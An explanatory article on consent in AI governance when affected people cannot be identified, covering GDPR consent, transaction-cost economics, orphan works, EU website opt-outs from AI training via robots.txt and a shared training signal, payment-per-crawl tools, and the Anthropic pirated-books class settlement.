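# Consent in AI governance when the affected people cannot be identified

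## What consent requires, and the ways affected people can be impossible to identify

Consent is the permission a person gives for an act that would otherwise wrong them or break the law. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, it comes up whenever a developer uses something that belongs to other people, depicts them or affects them. Companies train models on books, pictures and posts that others made. They process photographs of faces and other personal data, and a few ask members of the public how a model should behave. Many laws and proposals in this field depend on the agreement of the people affected, which assumes that somebody can find and ask them.

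Often the people whose consent is needed cannot be identified or reached. A novelist may have died and left her copyright to an heir whom no publisher can trace. A street photograph may show forty unnamed passers-by. The person whose face a stranger will paste into a fake video next year has no connection today with the company that makes the video tool. Here, an *unidentifiable party* is someone affected by a decision whom the decider cannot name or contact beforehand with reasonable effort. Governments, courts and companies have tried various substitutes for asking each person, including opt-out forms, compulsory licences and panels of randomly chosen citizens. How well a substitute works depends on what consent would have done for the people concerned and why they could not be reached.

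### What valid consent takes

The consent requirement developed in medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics that followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*). Medical ethicists later settled on three elements of consent: the person has adequate information, chooses without coercion and has the capacity to decide (summarised in Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*).

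The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains a more detailed version. According to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, consent is valid only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous. If a photo-editing app insists on location tracking and targeted advertising, consent is not free, because editing photographs needs neither. A single yes to several purposes is not specific. To be informed, people must know who will process their data, which data, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as agreement, and sensitive data such as health records or biometrics requires an express statement of consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation must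 then stop processing the data. The organisation must also be able to prove that it had consent.

These conditions all assume that the person is known. A company cannot inform someone it cannot reach, and it cannot stop processing a person's data on request if it doesn't know which data are theirs. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI makes the conditions hard to meet even when everyone is identified. A voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system cannot foresee the hate speech or political endorsements that the model could later produce in their voice. Withdrawing consent hardly works either, because the recordings influence the model's parameters during training, and removing that influence may require retraining the model completely.

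### Who has to act

An *opt-in* rule forbids a use until the affected person agrees, while an *opt-out* rule allows it until they object. Consent under the GDPR is opt-in. Much American privacy law is opt-out and relies on what *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) calls notice and choice, in which an organisation posts a privacy notice and treats everyone who continues to deal with it, or who fails to object, as having agreed.

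The choice between opt-in and opt-out determines who has to act. Under opt-in, the would-be user has to find people, explain the use and get their agreement, while under opt-out the affected people have to discover the use, find the form and fill it in. The result may well be the same under either rule for someone who is attentive, easy to reach and sure of her own mind. But someone who is never reached is treated as refusing under opt-in and as agreeing under opt-out, so the default alone decides the outcome. Solove sharply criticizes inferring agreement from inaction, which he says "signifies nothing". By the same reasoning, an absent owner's silence under an opt-in rule is not evidence that she objects.

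### Why cheap things go unlicensed

Economists approach the problem through bargaining. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. The third steer in the herd destroys a further 3 dollars' worth of crops each year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, he pays the farmer 3 dollars and keeps the steer only if it earns him more than that after his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him 3 dollars, so the legal rule changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

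Carried over to training data, the argument would make it unimportant for the use of a work whether the law gave the right to the author or to the developer. Whoever valued it more would end up with it, and only the direction of payment would differ. (Even this needs a qualification. As Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, pointed out, the person who starts with the right is richer for it, and richer people may hold out for more, so the final outcome can shift too.)

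Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Someone who wants a deal has to find out whom to deal with, tell them about it, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These *transaction costs* can be grouped into finding, informing, bargaining, paying and checking. Coase doesn't list payment separately, but it should be separate when the sums are tiny, because the fee for a bank transfer can exceed a royalty. When the total costs exceed the gain from a deal, no deal is made and the initial legal rule determines the outcome.

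Suppose a short story is worth 2 dollars to an AI developer as training material, and its owner would license it for 50 cents. A licence would leave them 1.50 dollars better off in total. But if finding the owner costs 30 dollars, the developer would lose at least 28.50 dollars by getting a licence, even before the cost of drafting a contract. So the developer leaves the story out or uses it without asking. Licensing more stories doesn't help if each requires a separate search, since a million such stories would be worth 2 million dollars but finding their owners would cost 30 million. If a registry cut the search cost to 1 dollar per story and there were no other costs, a licence would produce a combined gain of 50 cents.

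Under an opt-out rule, the owner must decide whether the search is worth the effort. An owner with 50 cents at stake will not spend an evening working out which developers hold her story, so her failure to object is little evidence of whether she would have objected had she known.

Libraries' attempts to clear old books for digitisation suggest that thirty dollars is a realistic figure. Stobo, Patterson and colleagues (2018) collected the earlier studies in *'I should like you to see them some time'*, while attempting to clear 432 items from a Scottish poet's scrapbooks. At Carnegie Mellon University, a librarian sought permission for 277 books. The effort cost about 48 dollars for each book in the sample, or 200 dollars for each permission obtained. For 19% of the titles, she could not locate the *rightholder*, the person or company that owns the copyright. About a third of the rightholders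 she did find never replied. Another project spent 8,000 dollars and cleared four works out of 8,400.

Much of the work comes from starting each search from scratch. A British Library study, summarised by infoDOCKET (2011), found that manual clearance took four hours a book, so clearing 500,000 books would take one person 1,000 years. A shared electronic registry cut the search to under five minutes a book, or roughly 21 years in total. Somebody has to build the registry first, and Stobo and colleagues describe a paradox in which the works that cost most to clear tend to have little commercial appeal, so their owners have little reason to invest in making them easy to license. Web text is probably harder to clear than library books, since a forum post is worth less than a book and seldom includes a publisher's address.

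### Ask first, pay afterwards, or forbid

If bargaining fails, the law can protect people without requiring a bargain. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished three kinds of legal protection. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants what another person is entitled to must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a *liability rule*, the taker may go ahead without agreement but must pay a price set by a court or other public body. If an entitlement is *inalienable*, the law bars its transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

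They argue for liability rules with the example of a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom privately values their parcel at 8,000 dollars. The 100,000 people of the neighbouring town would pay an average of 100 dollars each to turn the land into a park. The park is worth 10 million dollars to the town and the land is worth 8 million to its owners, so a sale could benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to claim that their parcel is worth more, to capture part of the 2 million dollar surplus. If enough of them hold out, the total demand passes 10 million and the town gets no park. A public valuation removes the owners' power to hold out, but it also overrides any owner who was telling the truth about a sentimental attachment. They concede that compulsory purchase may badly underpay such a person.

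Calabresi and Melamed defended inalienability, the rule that some entitlements cannot be sold, partly on behalf of third parties. A landowner who sells to a polluter injures neighbours who had no part in the sale and are too numerous to organise and pay him not to sell. If their combined losses plainly exceed what any polluter would pay, barring the sale costs less than setting up a way to value the harm. Some harms, such as the distress people feel at seeing others sold into slavery, have no acceptable price.

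Scholars still disagree about which rule should be the normal one. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles rejected the view that property rules are more efficient when transaction costs are low, and several property scholars replied that the examples in that literature were not about property law. A liability rule also has a practical problem when nobody can identify the affected people, because it removes the need to bargain but the money still has to reach someone. A developer who pays the official price for an untraceable owner's story has met his legal obligation, but the owner is no better off until somebody finds her.

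### Four ways to be out of reach

**Owners who exist but cannot be traced** are the most familiar group. The UK Intellectual Property Office (2014) calls a work an orphan when a diligent search fails to locate one or more of its rightholders. The office said that the owner then earns nothing and the public largely goes without the work. Because there is a specific person to find, searchers with more money or a better registry will find more of these owners. An owner may also turn up later, so any scheme for using orphan works has to provide for such claims.

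**People revealed by other people's data** include a guest in the background of a wedding photograph and a friend mentioned in a message. The uploader could often name the guest, but the company that receives the photograph cannot, and the uploader's agreement does not count as the guest's. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives smart homes and cameras in public spaces as other settings where notifying everyone is not feasible.

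**People who become victims only once somebody uses a system** cannot be identified beforehand by any amount of searching, because there is not yet a fact about who they are. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of road accidents. If drivers had to buy the right to injure someone in advance, they would have to negotiate with everyone they might hit, and nobody could afford to drive. Similarly, a tool that puts real faces into invented scenes could make a victim of anyone with a photograph online. The victim is often easy to identify afterward, which is why the law tends to handle such cases through compensation or a ban.

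**People affected diffusely or in the future** may be impossible to list. Coase's example was factory smoke, which affects a vast number of people in many occupations. He thought government regulation might well work better than private bargaining in such cases, though he warned that regulators are also costly and fallible and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. Vaccination raises a similar problem about benefits. *Would it be legally justified to impose vaccination in Israel?* explains that a health professional cannot predict which unvaccinated person a campaign will help, which makes individual informed consent an unrealistic condition for the campaign. People not yet born cannot be asked at all. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, concluded that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict inheritable genetic changes. Such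 restrictions would then need another justification, such as expected harm.

One item can involve several of these groups. An old crowd photograph may have a photographer nobody can trace and dozens of unidentified subjects, any of whom might appear in a fake made from it. A licence from the photographer's heirs would cover the copyright but not the subjects' consent.

### One refusal among a thousand

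Whether people who cannot be identified block a project also depends on what happens when somebody refuses. Consent is *divisible* when each person can give or refuse it separately, so one refusal removes only that person's item. If a developer asks 1,000 authors for one story each and ten decline, it can leave out those ten stories and train on the other 990. A decision is *indivisible* when it applies to everyone at once. For example, a rule on how a public chatbot answers medical questions affects even people who don't use the chatbot, because they live among people who do.

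Requiring everyone's consent to an indivisible decision amounts to giving each person a veto, and vetoes multiply quickly. Let each of 1,000 people agree with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them agree is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If 1,000 people each have a 99% chance of agreeing to a proposal, independently of one another, the chance that they all agree is about one in 23,000. For a 50% chance of unanimity, each person would have to agree with a probability of about 0.9993. In practice people share opinions, which makes unanimity likelier than this calculation implies. But people who can sell their veto may also withhold consent to get a higher price, as the landowners do in Calabresi and Melamed's example, which makes unanimity less likely.

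Training data can pass from one category to the other. A developer can easily delete one author's story while still assembling a data set. After training, honouring a single refusal may mean rebuilding the model for everyone, as Pistilli and Trevelin's point about withdrawal implies. When people get the chance to refuse therefore matters as much as the form of the refusal.

Both situations leave a role for a *proxy*, a body or procedure that decides, objects or collects money on behalf of people whom nobody has asked individually. When consent is divisible, a proxy avoids the work of negotiating with each person separately, and it can leave each of them free to withdraw from whatever it arranges. When the decision is indivisible, the proxy replaces the individual veto, so its legitimacy depends on its claim to speak for the rest. Kyi and colleagues would give the task to randomly selected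 "consent assemblies", but their proposal doesn't settle who counts as affected.

### The consent dilemma

One response to these problems is that individual consent was never worth much, even from people who can be identified. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, has made the best-known version of this argument. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2012) argues that the main obstacles are structural. Too many organisations hold data about each person for anyone to deal with them separately, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that each looked harmless when handed over, so nobody can weigh the risk at the time they consent.

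*Murky Consent* cites a 2008 study which estimated that reading privacy notices would take about 201 hours a year, and notices have grown longer since. Shortening them does not seem to help, because in one experiment it cites, simplified notices had essentially no effect on what readers understood. It also cites a survey in which 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a privacy policy guarantees the confidentiality of everything a company collects. Solove writes that after more than twenty-five years in the field he cannot say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell. He thinks opt-in provides better evidence of agreement than opt-out, but that it leads to so many requests that people click yes to be rid of them, so relying more on consent makes each consent less reliable.

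He still does not reject consent. If officials decided in advance which uses of data were acceptable, they would have to regulate countless small transactions and would override people who knowingly trade their location for a service or their shopping history for a discount. He argues that respecting autonomy means letting people make hasty or unwise choices. The consent dilemma is that asking people does not work well, but not asking takes the decision away from them. He proposes treating most privacy consent as a weak licence that regulators may overturn. Organisations would have to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

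The argument from autonomy is strongest when the affected person can be asked. If the law forbids a person to sell her data, she loses a choice she wanted to make. An untraceable rightholder loses no such choice when a developer fails to ask her, because nobody could have offered it. The law can still protect her claim to payment and her power to object when she appears. The wedding guest's case is harder because the uploader's freedom to share a photograph conflicts with the guest's freedom to stay out of a data set, and both are matters of autonomy.

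## Website opt-outs from AI training in the European Union

AI developers rely on an opt-out rule in European copyright law to collect training data. The rule lets them copy a news article from the web unless the rightholder has already objected in a form that software can read. Most of these objections are a few lines in a text file on a website, and often neither the author nor the website's owner wrote them.

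### How Article 4 works

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market governs website opt-outs from AI training. It covers text and data mining, which means using software to look for patterns in large amounts of material. According to Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company building a commercial model, may copy it for mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate form. For works on the open web, the directive's example of an appropriate form is "machine-readable means". If there is no valid reservation, the developer needs no licence. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, also obliges providers of general-purpose models to identify reservations and comply with them.

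The third step causes the most trouble, because the EU has no common standard for a valid reservation. In Germany, an online reservation is valid only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, while Slovak law does not require any particular form. In 2024 a Hamburg court remarked that a notice in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, and the appeal court later called the question disputed. An Amsterdam court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) argues that people rarely define "machine readable" precisely enough to act on.

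It is also unsettled whether Article 4 covers model training at all. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about this in a case involving a Google chatbot and a publisher's news articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the judges but does not bind them, treats the training questions as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still discussed them. He found that training involves copying works, but saw no conflict with their normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders, which favours applying the exception to training.

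*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, defends the opt-out as a compromise in which developers don't have to license every item separately and rightholders keep control over their works. Biga adds that this compromise requires standard, machine-readable reservations of rights. The rightholder must also be able to make a reservation, which depends on where the work is stored.

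### What a robots.txt file covers

Websites have used a file called robots.txt since the 1990s to tell crawlers, the programs that download web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. A site that wants to keep out two AI crawlers could publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, whose public archive of web pages is a major source of training data for many developers. The slash stands for the whole site.

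A crawler that follows the Robots Exclusion Protocol first downloads the site's robots.txt file and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds one, it applies that group and ignores any rules for crawlers in general. If two rules cover the same page, it follows the one with the longer, more specific path. If the file has rules only for other crawlers, or the site has no robots.txt file, the crawler treats the site as open.

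A robots.txt file is a request and does not block access to a site. As specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* explains, unidentified scrapers will ignore it, each subdomain needs its own copy, and blocking a crawler today does not remove pages from data sets that already contain them.

Article 4 gives rightholders the right to object, but whoever runs the server controls robots.txt. A crawler that obeys every robots.txt file can therefore still miss an author's objection. For example, if a novelist blocks every AI crawler on her own website but a reader pastes one of her stories into a forum that has no opt-out, the crawler finds no objection in the forum's file and copies the story. Conversely, a forum that blocks AI crawlers also withdraws the posts of members who would have been happy to contribute.

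OpenAI acknowledged this in a 2024 position paper, calling robots.txt incomplete because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. According to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. A contract can sometimes solve this problem, but the novelist has none with the forum. In the Hamburg case, the appeal court attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency was his licensee.

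Another option is to attach the objection to the work. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes opt-outs that are stored inside an image file and stay with it when someone copies or shares it. A photographer could use one without owning a website. But plain text has no comparable place for a hidden label, and anyone who re-saves an image without its metadata removes the opt-out.

### Who writes the opt-outs

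OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would respect robots.txt, and objections soon multiplied. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used training collections. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) summarizes their finding that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in those collections in April 2023, but more than 5% a year later. For the most actively maintained domains, the share was more than a quarter. Websites' terms of service often contradicted their robots.txt files.

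That audit covered what websites declared but not who had made the decision. Lawenda, at a computing centre in Poznań, tried to find out who had. In October 2026, he visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in Common Crawl's July to September crawls, along with Polish domains from some additional sources, and reached 3,445,751 sites. He counted a site as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or published another objection specific to AI or data mining. He then compared the sites' files with templates from web platforms to work out who had written them.

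Overall, 45,837 sites (1.33%) opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platforms and hosting companies that opt sites out by default accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Lawenda calls this *delegated consent*, a consent or opt-out signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users.

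The difference between a default and an optional setting is very large:

| Company | What happens if the owner does nothing | Share of the company's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Site opts out | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Site opts out | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare (managed robots.txt) | No opt-out | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | No opt-out | 0.19% |

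Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, produced most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the opt-out line had appeared on 23 of them between an August capture and a September one, which suggests a single software release. A trial shop he opened in November came with the opt-out setting already selected. If Shoptet's shops had no opt-out line, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to the rates in the other countries. In his statistical model, platforms account for 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany. The model measures only associations, but its results and the timing together make national differences in attitudes to AI an unlikely explanation.

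Lists of domains taken from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely enter its archive. Lawenda measured the error in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains. He drew 10,000 at random and could reach 7,787. Of these, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third. Blocks on Common Crawl's crawler explain the difference. Among sites missing from the list, 2.75% had such a block, compared with 0.35% of sites on it, while other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups.

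The random Slovak sample also suggests that the list overstates the share of opt-outs produced by platform defaults, which was 30% in the sample and 71% on the list. The Czech figure of 78% comes from the same kind of list and is probably too high as well. Files that matched no template or shared copy produced 47% of the opt-outs in the random sample, but not all such files are the owners' own work, since 43% of those in the study appeared to be software-generated.

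Some opt-outs are not recorded in any of these files. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, can block crawlers in its own network. Chowdhury reports that, from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare plans to block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising on every newly added domain. An owner who never opens the settings page would then be refusing AI training without knowing it, and Lawenda's crawl would not detect the refusal.

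### What a low opt-out rate shows about owners

Opt-out rates depend on platform defaults, so a rate of 1.33% doesn't show that almost nobody minds AI training. If the owners on two shop platforms want the same thing but only 2% of them ever open the settings page, at least 98% of sites will refuse training on a platform that opts everyone out, compared with at most 2% on one that leaves the setting off. IdoSell and Squarespace look much like these two platforms, so neither company's figure is good evidence of what its customers want. Very few owners act in favour of training either, with only about 1% of the Shoptet shops carrying a line that permits all uses.

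It is an open question whether a platform's default opt-out legally counts as the rightholder's decision, and the validity of many opt-outs in Lawenda's study depends on the answer.

Counting sites also understates how much text is off limits. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 3.4% of a random sample of domains but on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites worldwide fully blocked GPTBot. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand, 34.2% in a separate sample of news outlets, and 4.0% among shopping sites in the top million. In Lawenda's data too, sites on a popularity ranking opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest.

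Popular sites have staff who can edit a robots.txt file, and they often have more valuable text to protect. A small business may want as much exposure as it can get. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites, which exist largely to be found. Only 18 blocked a training crawler, and 467 did not mention any AI crawler. (The researchers run a company that measures visibility in AI answers.) Some of those 467 companies may have chosen exposure deliberately, while others may never have thought about it, but their files look the same. Lawenda suggests surveying owners about whether they know the setting exists.

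The low rate shows how few sites have published an objection that a developer can read. It shows nothing about authors without a website, because they could not have affected it. Biga's claim that the opt-out leaves rightholders in control is reasonable for a newspaper with a technical department, but much weaker for a poet whose work appears mainly on other people's websites.

### Whether crawlers obey

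An opt-out works only if crawlers follow it. In one of the main tests, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how often bots fetched and obeyed them. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary, compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the instructions became stricter. This is discouraging for training opt-outs, which usually bar crawlers from a whole site. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that both this test and another 2025 study, by Liu, Luo and colleagues, found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected the instructions.

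Kim and colleagues could only assess bots that identified themselves, not scrapers that pretend to be ordinary visitors. Good results for declared crawlers therefore do not establish that refusals keep text out of training data. In August 2025, Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, a website that relies on robots.txt has no way to check a visitor's identity.

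Text can also reach a model even when crawlers comply with opt-outs. Many sites block GPTBot but allow the separate OpenAI crawler that fetches a page when a user asks about it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, text from such a page could end up in the training data. Models can also be trained on copies archived before a site opted out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web text, and found that over 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from domains that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025.

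### The shared training signal of October 2026

A website owner who wants to refuse training has had to learn the name of each company's crawler and keep the list up to date. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single shared instruction, and Anthropic, whose engineer Kevin Kelley wrote the specification, said it had started building support. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from the draft:

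```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler has this name. Companies that take part look for the group and treat "Disallow" as an objection to training and "Allow" as agreement to it. This site allows training only on its press kit. The group doesn't stop anyone from downloading the pages, so an owner who wants to block a crawler still needs a rule that names it.

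By the end of October, none of the four companies had announced that the signal was working. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and gives the timing as "in the coming months". Anthropic gave no date.

The signal is also not yet a standard. An IETF working group has spent nearly two years on a shared vocabulary for AI preferences and a way to attach those preferences to websites. Kelley's proposal is a separate, individual draft that the group has not adopted. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. Even the more advanced vocabulary, Keller and Thomson's (2026) *AI Preference Vocabulary*, carries a notice that its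 contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Cooper thinks the signal's formal status may not matter much if the four companies use it and enough websites adopt it.

The draft's largest omission is the use of web pages after training. AI products increasingly look up pages when a user asks a question, and the draft provides no general way to refuse that use or to state a preference about search. Cooper finds this striking because Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the entire web search market, could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. Google will also use the new signal to keep pages out of some Gemini answers, but AI summaries in its search engine have a separate control. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* warns that sites using that control receive no traffic from those features.

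Owners who do nothing can lose an objection they have already made. Rijo reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch to keep their objection. Under the new draft, a general ban on all crawlers doesn't count as an objection to training. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only general rules, so those owners would have to add to their files to express any preference through the signal.

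A publisher that knows about the signal can object with two lines instead of a growing list of names. The signal does not help the novelist on the forum, because it still has to go in the forum's file. It also does not record whether a person or a platform added it. Like the browser signals people use to object to the sale of their data, it works only if the recipient accepts it as the user's choice.

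### A European registry of opt-outs

A central registry could record objections that apply wherever a work appears online. If it listed works, the novelist could register her story once, and a developer could check a copy from the forum against the entry. In October 2026 this was still a proposal. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from Creative Commons, which publishes widely used free licences, asks for a common opt-out standard and an EU registry. It says that developers do not respect existing tools and that the copyright status of material is hard to determine. It also proposes a levy to support openly available information.

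In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on technical protocols for reserving rights, with a view to listing the ones it recognises. Developers could use the list to see which signals to look for, but it would not record who had objected to the use of which work. The Commission had not published the list by October 2026. By then it had also opened a broader consultation on copyright and AI, which ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Industry groups are wary of a European solution. In *Copyright & AI*, Wham (2026) urges the Commission to support international standards and avoid mandating opt-out tools that he considers ineffective and expensive.

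A registry's usefulness to untraceable authors would depend on what it listed. A list of websites would have the same weakness as robots.txt. A list of works would need some way to recognise excerpts, translations and altered copies, and somebody would have to check that the person registering a work owned it. Either list would still be an opt-out, so it would protect only registered owners. An heir who doesn't know that she inherited a copyright will not register it, and a developer would be free to treat the missing entry as permission.

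### Can software negotiate the licences?

If the obstacle is the cost of making a deal, perhaps software can lower that cost enough for everyone. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has run a private trial called Pay Per Crawl, which lets a website allow, block or charge each AI crawler it identifies. A crawler that is charged receives a price instead of the page, and Cloudflare handles the payment. A year later, Cloudflare began experimenting with paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of downloads had proved a poor guide to value.

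Chowdhury's terms.txt is an open design for the same purpose, with a working prototype but no reported use by publishers. A website posts a file with separate terms for search, training and other purposes. One sample line sets a price of $0.002 for each training request. The crawler sends a signed request that names its operator and purpose, along with a payment voucher if the page costs money. The server checks all of this, delivers the page and issues a signed receipt. The checks add 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request.

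This clearly lowers the cost of informing, one of the five transaction costs, because a crawler can read the terms without anyone writing a letter. Bargaining is also simpler, because the crawler can either accept the posted price or leave. The largest saving may be in payment, since a voucher can carry a sum far too small for a bank transfer. If the short story with a 50-cent asking price were on its owner's website, she could post that price, and a developer who valued the story at 2 dollars could buy it in a fraction of a second. At the sample rate of 0.002 dollars per download, she would need 250 downloads to earn the same amount, but a developer building a training set may need only one.

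A receipt proves that a named company received a page under stated terms but, as Chowdhury acknowledges, it cannot show what the company did next. A company whose crawler declares "search" as its purpose can still pass the text to a training team. The website would have to discover this from later behaviour and rely on a contract. The system also cannot force a scraper to sign its requests.

Finding the owner still takes work, because Pay Per Crawl and terms.txt let a crawler identify the website but don't establish who owns the words on it. This hardly matters for a newspaper that holds the rights to its articles. Large publishers have also sold access without such tools. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found several, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, that let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking other crawlers.

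Automated payment could make matters worse in the case of the copied story. The forum could post a price, accept the developer's money and issue a valid receipt without the novelist's knowledge. The developer might reasonably believe it had bought a licence, although the forum had no right to sell one. Software agents that negotiated the price would have the same problem, because an agent can bargain only for someone who has appointed it, and an untraceable owner has not appointed one. Paying the novelist requires either a body that can act without being appointed, as happens under an extended collective licence, or a record that connects the text to her.

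## Two class settlements: Anthropic's pirated books and Clearview AI's face database

An American class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, including people who have never heard of the case. The lawyers don't need each member's signature, so a court can award money to a member nobody has traced, or end that person's claim. US courts have recently used this procedure for two groups affected by AI companies. One group owns the copyright in books that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded from pirate libraries, and the lawyers could list those books. The other group is everyone in the United States whose face is in the database of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and the lawyers had no way to list those faces.

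### How a few plaintiffs can bind everyone else

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 governs these cases. The people who sue, called class representatives, ask a judge to certify a class, a defined group whose claims are similar enough to decide together. If the two sides settle, the judge first reviews the deal and orders the lawyers to notify the class members. After a hearing, the judge decides whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

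A member who hears about the settlement can claim a share of the money, object while staying in the class, or opt out and keep the right to sue separately. A member who does nothing stays in the class and gives up the claims the settlement covers. This is an opt-out rule, like Article 4 of the EU directive. But in a class settlement, the class representatives owe the silent members a duty of loyalty, and the judge has to act almost as their trustee.

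The notice doesn't have to reach everyone. Rule 23 requires the best notice practicable, including individual notice to every member the lawyers can identify through reasonable effort. The Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), in the Anthropic case, accepts that some owners might not hear of the settlement in time and cites an earlier ruling that actual notice is not required. An owner can therefore lose her claim in a case she knew nothing about, provided the lawyers made a reasonable effort to identify and notify her.

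### From downloaded files to a list of books

Anthropic downloaded books from the pirate sites Library Genesis (LibGen), in June 2021, and Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on their books was fair use, an American exception that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, at least on the evidence before him.

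He then certified a class for the piracy alone, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion before trial. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on any part of the two pirate collections. The settlement therefore compensates owners for the pirated copies and doesn't license Anthropic to train on their books.

The Romance Studio, a website, gives an estimate of 7 million downloaded e-books. The final Works List, which defines the class, has 482,460 entries, or about seven for every hundred files. Many of the missing files were duplicates. Others failed one of the conditions for a place on the list, which Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* sets out for its members:

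- The book had an ISBN, the standard number that publishers give to books, or an ASIN, Amazon's product number.
- Somebody registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of its first publication.
- The registration also came either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

For example, a novel published in January 2015 and registered in March 2018 qualifies. If the publisher had waited until February 2021 to register it, the novel would have missed the five-year limit. A novel published in January 2021 and registered in December 2022 would not qualify either, because it was registered after both the download and the three-month limit.

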